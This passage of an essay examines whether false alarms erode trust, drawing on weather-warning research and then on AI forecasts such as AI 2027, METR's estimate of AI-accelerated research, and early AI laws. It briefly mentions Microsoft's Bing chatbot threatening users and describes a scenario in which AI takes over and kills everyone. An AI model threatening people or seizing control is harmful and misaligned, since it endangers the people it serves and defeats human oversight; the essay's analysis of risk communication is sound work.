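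In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. People in such experiments tend to respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how often they are true. Roulston and Smith assumed a similar relation in their model. Responding this way is a poor strategy when missing a true alarm is very harmful.

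LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether reducing false alarms or improving the information would do more to make people follow advice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in detail. Psychology students played road maintenance managers over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer recommended salting when the probability of freezing was above a threshold that differed between groups, and some groups also saw the probability itself. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students, who also rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

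| Computer recommends salting at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust rose a little as false alarms became rarer, but raising the threshold from 10% to 40% lowered the share of false alarms by only 15 percentage points, and the computer then missed most of the freezing nights. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice.

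Adding the probability to the 20% advice worked better. Students followed the advice more closely, and the average expected cost of a decision fell from $1,050 to $991. Following the advice every time would have lowered it to $920, so adding the probability closed a little under half of the gap. The gain in trust was only marginally significant.

The experiment is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect because in every group, more than half of the recommendations were false. The students might have trusted the computer much more if it had been right nine times in ten. They also had only a few dollars at stake.

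A more recent experiment compared the effects of false alarms and missed warnings. As Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues (2023) had people spend points on protection over ten simulated seasons, some with extreme weather. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they received a warning, because they stopped trusting forecasts of safety. Forecasters who withhold warnings to protect their credibility can therefore still lose it. With AI, people could react this way only if they survived the missed disaster and had time to prepare for another.

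### Tornado and hurricane warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after allowing for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, summarise the increase in casualties as 29 to 40%. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter had no record of what people did when they heard the warnings.

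Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone in 17 places, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning there. People were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves where the false-alarm ratio was higher, and each extra percentage point lowered the odds of acting by about 2%. If 70% of people would normally act, a ratio ten points higher would reduce that to about 66%. The effect on sheltering was larger, with a ten-point increase lowering the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by almost 40%.

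Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach gave an interview. A bigger problem is that the false-alarm ratio was calculated for whole counties, so the 804 interviews provide only about 17 values of it. Any other difference between those counties could have produced the pattern.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in a much larger sample. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to county records. The actual false-alarm ratio made no significant difference to whether people said they had acted on a past alert. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and the odds rose by just under 1% for each extra percentage point in their estimate. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) had found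 that such people were less likely to take shelter.

The survey by Lim and colleagues provides little evidence about how people behave where tornado warnings are usually right. The actual false alarm ratio averaged about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

Research on hurricanes has mostly found that false alarms have little effect. LeClerc cites field data suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied responses to repeated evacuation orders and also found that false alarms had little influence on later decisions. Residents were less bothered by false alarms than by official orders that seemed to ignore their circumstances.

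Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows overall. Trainor and colleagues wrote that much of the research on hazards suggests no cry-wolf effect, though they thought the newer tornado studies had reopened the question. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises in a briefing that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. A small effect that builds up slowly would fit both statements, since a survey taken after a single event could easily miss it.

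### Why the findings conflict

People seem to have little idea how often warnings are false. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. Respondents to the later surveys guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, less than half the true figure, and their guesses did not correlate with the records for their own counties.

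It is therefore puzzling that the actual ratio seems to have affected behaviour in the 17 counties. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, just as someone can stop taking an unreliable bus without knowing how often it is late. Or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected behaviour.

Lim and colleagues may have found a positive link because taking warnings seriously leads people to notice false alarms, rather than the other way around. Someone who goes down to the basement at every warning has more reason to remember the false alarms than someone who ignores every warning.

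People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. Official statistics count a false alarm even when a tornado misses the area under warning and hits the next town. Anyone who sees that damage has good reason to heed the next warning, which they wouldn't get from a false alarm under a clear sky.

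After a false alarm, many people are glad that nothing happened. Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel when a tornado warning proves false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher than during the warning, and anger was no higher. About 58% said that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, so some must have agreed with both statements.

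People may not have time to look for more information. In the small town of Carnation, Washington, a faulty siren announced eight times in four years that the dam upstream had failed, when it had not. The first time, residents jammed the roads. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site after each alarm and found nobody coming. One woman who fled from the first alarm would have at most an hour if the dam did fail. She said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably wrong.

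Hurricane studies find less of a cry-wolf effect than some tornado studies do, although one would expect people to lose patience sooner with warnings that take more time and money to obey. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. That is less than an hour per person each year, whereas evacuating before a hurricane can take days and cost a household a lot of money. Perhaps people forgive hurricane forecasters because they can watch the storm on the news for days and see it hit somewhere else.

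Explaining a false alarm may help preserve trust, but the evidence is mixed. Breznitz told his volunteers that he had cancelled the shock because of information he didn't have when he made the threat, but this did not restore his credibility. Dow and Cutter suggested that people who understand why an alarm was false will respond just as readily to the next one. An explanation that people can check for themselves, such as that a storm changed course, is probably more convincing than the word of the person who raised the alarm. At the time of the telephone interviews, the National Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

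The service has since tried to issue fewer false alarms. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quoted Simmons as saying that forecasters were no more skilful than before and had merely raised their threshold for warning. As a result they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, but LeClerc's results suggest it may not earn forecasters much trust.

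### What stating the probability changes

Students generally made better decisions when they saw the probability of freezing, but LeClerc's earlier experiments had an exception. Salting was worthwhile when the probability was above about 17%, but between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the expected temperature. Those who saw it may have thought a one-in-five chance of freezing was too small to justify paying for salt.

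Many people who warn about AI ask others to act on probabilities in this range or below it. As Alexander's example showed, a forecaster who states a small probability loses little credibility when nothing happens, but may persuade fewer people to prepare. Giving people both the probability and a recommendation seems the best compromise, since students who received both made the best decisions. An official might say that the chance is only 10%, but that preparing is still worthwhile because the loss would be so large.

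LeClerc also considered making small probabilities more persuasive by comparing them with the usual risk. A forecaster could say that the odds of extreme cold tonight are 13 times higher than on a typical winter night. Doctors do something similar when they tell smokers they are almost six times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, instead of telling them their risk is about 1.25%. LeClerc notes that such comparisons can be too persuasive and lead people to take precautions that aren't worth the cost.

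They would also be hard to apply to AI. LeClerc could calculate the usual risk from about a century of temperature records, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

### How far the results apply to AI warnings

Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and everyone knows within an hour or so whether they were right. Warnings about transformative AI are rare and global, usually have no exact date, and come from groups that disagree with one another. Some of these differences would reduce the loss of credibility from a false alarm, but more of them would probably increase it.

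Perhaps the most damaging difference is that people who warn of an AI catastrophe have no successes to point to. About a quarter of tornado warnings are right, and even the worst version of LeClerc's computer was right on 18 nights out of 56. Tornadoes elsewhere also remind people that the danger is real, but a global catastrophe can't hit other places first, so no one gets that reminder. Smaller AI accidents might show that the warnings had some basis, as funnel clouds that never touch down might for tornado warnings, though people could also take the accidents as proof that the harm is manageable.

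Complying with an AI warning, for example by delaying a new model, can also cost far more than sheltering from a tornado. If nothing happens, those who paid will probably want someone to blame. The public may not feel much relief either, because most people weren't frightened to begin with.

Warnings with vague dates should damage credibility less, because there is no set date on which they prove wrong. The closest parallel is probably Australian bushfire warnings, which Mackie (2014) studied in *Warning fatigue* by interviewing people in fire-prone areas. Authorities warn of fires every year, but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that people who were tired of warnings paid less attention to them, but that this fatigue was unexpectedly highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. Such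 fatigue therefore isn't permanent, and attention may recover when the danger feels close.

Mackie also discusses Turner's study of people in Los Angeles County, who in 1976 heard predictions of a great earthquake in the near future. Turner expected them to grow disillusioned as they waited, but they became less sceptical. This is mildly encouraging for people who issue long-range warnings about AI. But Mackie objects that Turner tested whether people came to think the original alarm was unjustified, not whether a series of warnings wore them down.

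Having many groups issue AI warnings could either limit or spread the loss of trust after a false alarm. Officials who follow the subject can tell forecasters apart, so a failed warning from one group needn't reduce their trust in the rest. The general public is more likely to remember only that "AI experts" were wrong. Americans receive official tornado warnings from a single agency that has nothing to sell, yet a third of those Trainor and colleagues interviewed still thought of false alarms as unjustified. People who hear an AI company warn about its own technology can easily dismiss the warning as marketing, and the company's critics will encourage them to do so.

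We therefore can't estimate from weather research how much credibility a false alarm about AI would lose. In the earlier testing example, one false alarm reduced the share of the loss that testing prevents from 50% to 40%. That is a steeper fall than Trainor and colleagues' results imply for a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio, and Lim and colleagues found no fall. A fall that steep is still plausible for AI, given how it differs from weather, but no experiment supports a particular figure.

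Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary people deciding whether to take shelter, but preparation for AI depends mainly on officials and company executives, and there is much less evidence about how false alarms affect them. Officials and executives have to worry about ridicule as well as wasted effort. Mackie found in earlier research that New Zealanders who had taken warnings about H5N1 bird flu seriously were mocked by people they knew when it proved less serious than predicted.

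Fear of raising another false alarm can also lead officials to withhold warnings. When Hurricane Alicia approached the Texas coast in 1983, officials who had previously ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary decided not to recommend another, because they worried that people would accuse them of being wrong again. Alicia killed 21 people. Surveys of how the public responds to warnings can't measure this effect, because the public never receives the warning.

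## How short AI forecasts have affected their authors' credibility

Past AI warnings are more direct evidence about lost credibility than tornado warnings are. The public record begins in 2019 and includes a forecast that officials dismissed in 2025 and that its authors largely returned to in 2026. The record is hard to interpret because critics often remember a warning as more extreme or more exact than it was.

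### GPT-2 and the warnings of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but didn't publish the full version. Critics still cite this as an early case of crying wolf, in which OpenAI called a rather weak text generator too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's actual warning, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was milder. The company warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam, but did not predict a catastrophe. It admitted that it wasn't sure its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give people more time to discuss the risks.

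OpenAI immediately published a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full model's size, then one about a quarter of the size in May. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Its research partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI published the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that the company thought both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating.

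The precaution therefore delayed the release by nine months, and OpenAI could have ended the delay at any time. It may not have prevented much, since five other groups had the model, but it did little harm. The exaggerated version of the story has some basis, though. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander describes Dario Amodei, who signed the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, as constantly insisting inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release.

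In 2023 prominent scientists and AI executives signed public warnings about AI, including one that it could cause human extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, worried that the campaign had been too successful too soon. He thought AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would have seen years of benefits and some ordinary harms, and the 2023 warnings would look silly just as the real danger was beginning.

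Ó hÉigeartaigh advised campaigners to admit that they didn't know the date. He also advised them to stay on good terms with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers would quite likely look right in five years. He wanted campaigners to consider how a quiet decade would embarrass the politicians who had spoken up. A commenter replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think anyone had raised a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Someone else objected that impressive AI would seem harmless, because people would enjoy its benefits without seeing a catastrophe.

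Two of the best-known AI warnings of 2023, the open letter that asked for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction, gave no date for a disaster. Hinton did give a range of 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people, but it runs until 2043. Critics who say these warnings have already failed are treating a request for caution as a prediction.

A proposal can damage credibility even if it doesn't forecast a date. In 2023, The Future Society, a policy non-profit, suggested strict rules for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold was 10^23 training operations, and Meta had already given away a model above that level. A reader could reasonably conclude that the threshold was alarmist.

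### What *AI 2027* predicted

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

Kokotajlo had earned some of the attention. In 2021 he described how AI would develop over the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Alexander's blog, praises how much of it came true. One of his misses was the timing of American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Alexander also helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but forecasts can clearly build credibility as well as destroy it, depending on how good they are.

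The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than either lead author's median forecast for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, and he changed it to 2028 two months before publication. The launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

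In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the AI 2027 team tried to depict what it thought most likely, and that it's debatable whether this meant the median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) or the mode (the single most likely year). Because AGI might take many decades, the median is later than the mode. A forecaster can therefore consistently think 2027 is the most likely single year and still expect AGI to arrive after it, though few people who saw the title *AI 2027* would have guessed this.

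### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model made him feel "useless". It set records on standard tests but had technical bugs, and many users found it worse in daily use. Within days, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that the situation could change.

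In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks disputed a prediction that the leading AI model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. His criticism was about how AI would develop rather than when. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, did address timing, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

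In August 2025, none of *AI 2027*'s predictions about AGI had come due, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was the end of 2029. The scenario's rapid take-off happens in 2027, so close competition in August 2025 was hardly evidence against it. A disappointing model was weak evidence against short timelines, but it couldn't prove them wrong.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for one of the larger models it was planning. Because it didn't, the article said, people would believe that progress was slowing, and policymakers would see less need to prepare. If Transformer was right, forecasters lost credibility partly because OpenAI had oversold a product and named it badly.

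A journalist then interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance for MIT Technology Review, and introduced the results in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Toner feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest", which was unlikely to persuade anyone who agreed with them.

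The statement he made that November was more useful. He wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, that his median had been later than 2027 when he published the scenario, and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a retraction. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and now complained that Washington had built its policy on a fantasy. He also declared that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That went much further than Kokotajlo had. The Kokotajlo figures that Ord used a few months later still put the chance of AI matching top experts arriving in that term at 28%.

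Marcus reported that Krishnan, an official, was angry at having been sold a false story. Krishnan had already dismissed imminent AGI in August, so he can't have lost much faith in it in November, and the report is not clear evidence that he lost trust in a forecaster.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive moved later for about nine months, then returned to earlier dates. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

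| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The group publishes *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Marcus calls the scenario postponed |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Newspapers report a delay |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improve faster than the group expected |

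Press coverage in January made the change look larger and simpler than it was. Inc. magazine reported in a headline that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. Several articles compared the year previously given as most likely with a new figure that depended on Lifland's assumptions, and attributed the new figure to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project objected to the coverage but conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

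In February 2026 the group checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The largest disappointment was on a test of programming ability. The best score was 72% when they wrote the scenario, and they predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

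They were grading their own predictions, but they don't seem to have been generous. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they chose the lower figure of 65% because they thought it a better guide. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. As more data came in, the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

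*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but its error was smaller than its critics implied. When progress runs at two-thirds of the predicted speed, a forecast this short is off by a year or two, not by decades.

The group next revised its forecasts for an easier milestone than AGI, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length required, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

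Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group does so in public. But a median that moves by 18 months in a single quarter is too unstable for anyone to plan around the exact year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as of August was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

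### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

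The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the test results, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Much of the data also comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

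A month earlier, however, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. Both findings could be right, since the companies may differ and test scores could improve faster even if the whole research process didn't. But a reader who judged short timelines by Google's finding would find them much less credible than one who judged by METR's.

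METR's estimate was the main reason Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. They calculated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this one measure. Simple extrapolations then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. That is a serious miss and should lower trust in the model, even though it makes the group's general warning look better. Many others were surprised too. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected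 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

None of this shows whether *AI 2027* was right. Automated coding comes first, then the superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence, and nobody has announced reaching any of these milestones.

The November forecast puts the group's reputation at greater risk than the original scenario did. In 2025 its members could truthfully tell critics that 2027 was not their median. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they can't say the same about that forecast. If companies keep developing AI at full speed and no such system exists by the start of 2028, the group will deserve to lose some credibility, roughly in proportion to the probability it gave.

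METR's credibility could also suffer from imprecise reporting. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-defined tasks or the range. If later work puts the figure at 1.4, people who read only the summary may think METR exaggerated, even though its report included that figure.

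### Whether the warnings are marketing

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for slower progress, and critics had begun to question their motives as well as the dates they predicted. Some thought the warnings were advertising, because AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of office work. Others thought the companies wanted to distract people from present harms, or to have governments ban smaller competitors.

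Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry had imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball complained that reporters hardly asked where such claims came from, because they assumed that people who make a technology must understand it best.

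Alexander replied a week later that the theories about motives were plainly false. He pointed out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander also showed that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

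The warnings began years before there were chatbots to sell, which is good evidence against the charge that they were an insincere way to sell them. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. So a commercial interest in AI doesn't reliably lead people to warn about its dangers.

But Ball thinks the companies have probably come to believe their own myth, and he doesn't accuse them of lying. He objects that their framing of the subject has crowded out others. A survey of AI researchers can't refute that, because the researchers may share the framing. A sincere warning can also be profitable. Marcus argued in 2025 that *AI 2027*, though written by independent people, was free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic because it helped convince investors that AGI was near.

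In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blamed short timelines for encouraging both investment in AI and its military use. He argued that officials who heard AI would soon decide the fate of nations wanted to control it and began using unreliable systems in war. If he is right, a premature warning can speed up the danger it describes, which is worse than a loss of trust. But his evidence is mostly that the investment and military interest came after the forecasts. Governments and investors had other reasons to want AI, including the products themselves, and he doesn't show how much of either the forecasts caused.

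The suspicion that short forecasts are marketing does damage even when it is unfair, because the best evidence about AI progress is inside the companies. METR's estimate depends on data that Anthropic supplied and then partly withheld. People who already think Anthropic exaggerates what its products can do have little reason to believe that the withheld evidence is the strongest. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, which would at least let people with no commercial interest see what METR saw.

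### How one group's date becomes everyone's

People who worry about AI disagree widely about when it will become dangerous. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using its own definition, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time.

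Critics of short AI forecasts rarely distinguish among forecasters. Sacks wrote about "doomers" as though they all had one theory, and Krishnan judged the idea of imminent AGI without making allowance for people who had never expected it. Busy officials may be no better than the general public at telling forecasters apart.

Forecasters have an incentive to publish early dates. A group that puts an early year in its report's title gets most of the attention. Marcus notes, for example, that Vice President JD Vance mentioned *AI 2027* by name. If the year passes without the forecast coming true, the loss of trust spreads to researchers who gave later dates or none. Those researchers can't protect themselves by staying vague, because people will judge them by someone else's date. Economists would expect this to produce too many striking dates, just as they expect a factory that doesn't pay for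 its pollution to pollute too much.

Forecasting groups have reason to display their medians as prominently as their stories. Dates are still useful, since Redwood Research could put odds on Anthropic's forecast only because Anthropic had named one. Researchers who expect later dates can also protect their credibility by publishing them before the early forecasts fail. Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance in advance, which will look much better in mid-2027 than claiming afterwards that it had always had doubts.

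### Measuring the loss of credibility

Angry posts by officials are easy to find, but they don't clearly show that forecasters have lost credibility. Sacks and Krishnan worked for an administration that already disliked AI regulation, and they might have opposed regulation whatever Kokotajlo had predicted. Showing a real loss of credibility would require finding someone who was ready to act on one warning, saw it fail, and then refused to act on the next.

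The evidence from legislators is mixed. California passed SB 53, the first major American AI safety law, in September 2025, a month after Krishnan had declared the idea of imminent AGI disproven. Obsolete also mentions new interest in AGI among some members of Congress that year. But the California bill was well advanced before GPT-5 came out, so its passage shows only that disappointment with the model wasn't enough to stop it.

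The reaction to Coxon's resignation a year later is better evidence that the audience was still listening. Ball remarks that people had been making the same claims for years, yet Coxon's set off a frenzied debate among politicians. If the failed hype of 2025 had led people to ignore such warnings, a junior researcher's posts should have drawn little attention. But AI had improved a lot in the meantime, and this new evidence may have outweighed a real loss of trust.

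The researcher survey that Alexander cites can't settle whether short AI forecasts have hurt their authors' credibility. It measured specialists' views of the danger in 2024, before the disappointment over GPT-5, rather than the public's views of the people who warn about it. Polls about AI in general have a similar weakness if they measure only worry, because someone who fears for her job may worry more about AI every year while trusting AI forecasters less.

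A useful poll would ask the same people the same questions about trust before and after a forecast failed. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they tell a random half of the participants that a well-known group predicted AGI too early, then ask everyone how seriously they take a warning from a different scientist who has never given a date. The difference between the two halves would show how much people hold one group's mistake against someone else. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 offers an unusually good opportunity for a before-and-after poll, because pollsters know the date in advance and still have a year to ask the first round of questions.

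## What early AI laws have cost

A law passed too early is harder to correct than a forecast whose date was too early, because the legislature has to find the votes to change it. The European Union, the American government and several American states have all made AI rules since 2023. Their record shows some of what early rules have cost and how easily governments can correct them.

### The evidence dilemma

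The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready, and it may then be too late to address some dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law, adds that a premature response can entrench policies that don't work.

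Politicians often try to avoid the dilemma by asking for evidence first. While California's legislature was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours inaction, because evidence can be missing for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. An unprecedented disaster also has no past cases to serve as evidence. The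 space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before its tenth, when it exploded.

Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research. That is a good reason to check who is asking, but a self-serving request can still be justified. In 1977, for example, Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin that later research showed to be unnecessary.

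Casper and colleagues offer a partial way out of the dilemma by treating two sorts of rule differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like compulsory nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registers of large models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

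This matches the two-period example in which testers learn mainly by testing, so a government that waits learns nothing. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, since at worst some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. That seems right for registration, but it is much less safe to assume the same of process rules in general, because most of the duties the EU postponed in 2026 are process rules.

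### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange for human oversight, and check that the system complies with the Act before selling it.

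Very little of this has to do with transformative AI. The Act's high-risk rules mostly address harms that were already possible when the Commission drafted them. The Act comes closest to early preparation, in the sense used here, in its duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those duties late in the negotiations.

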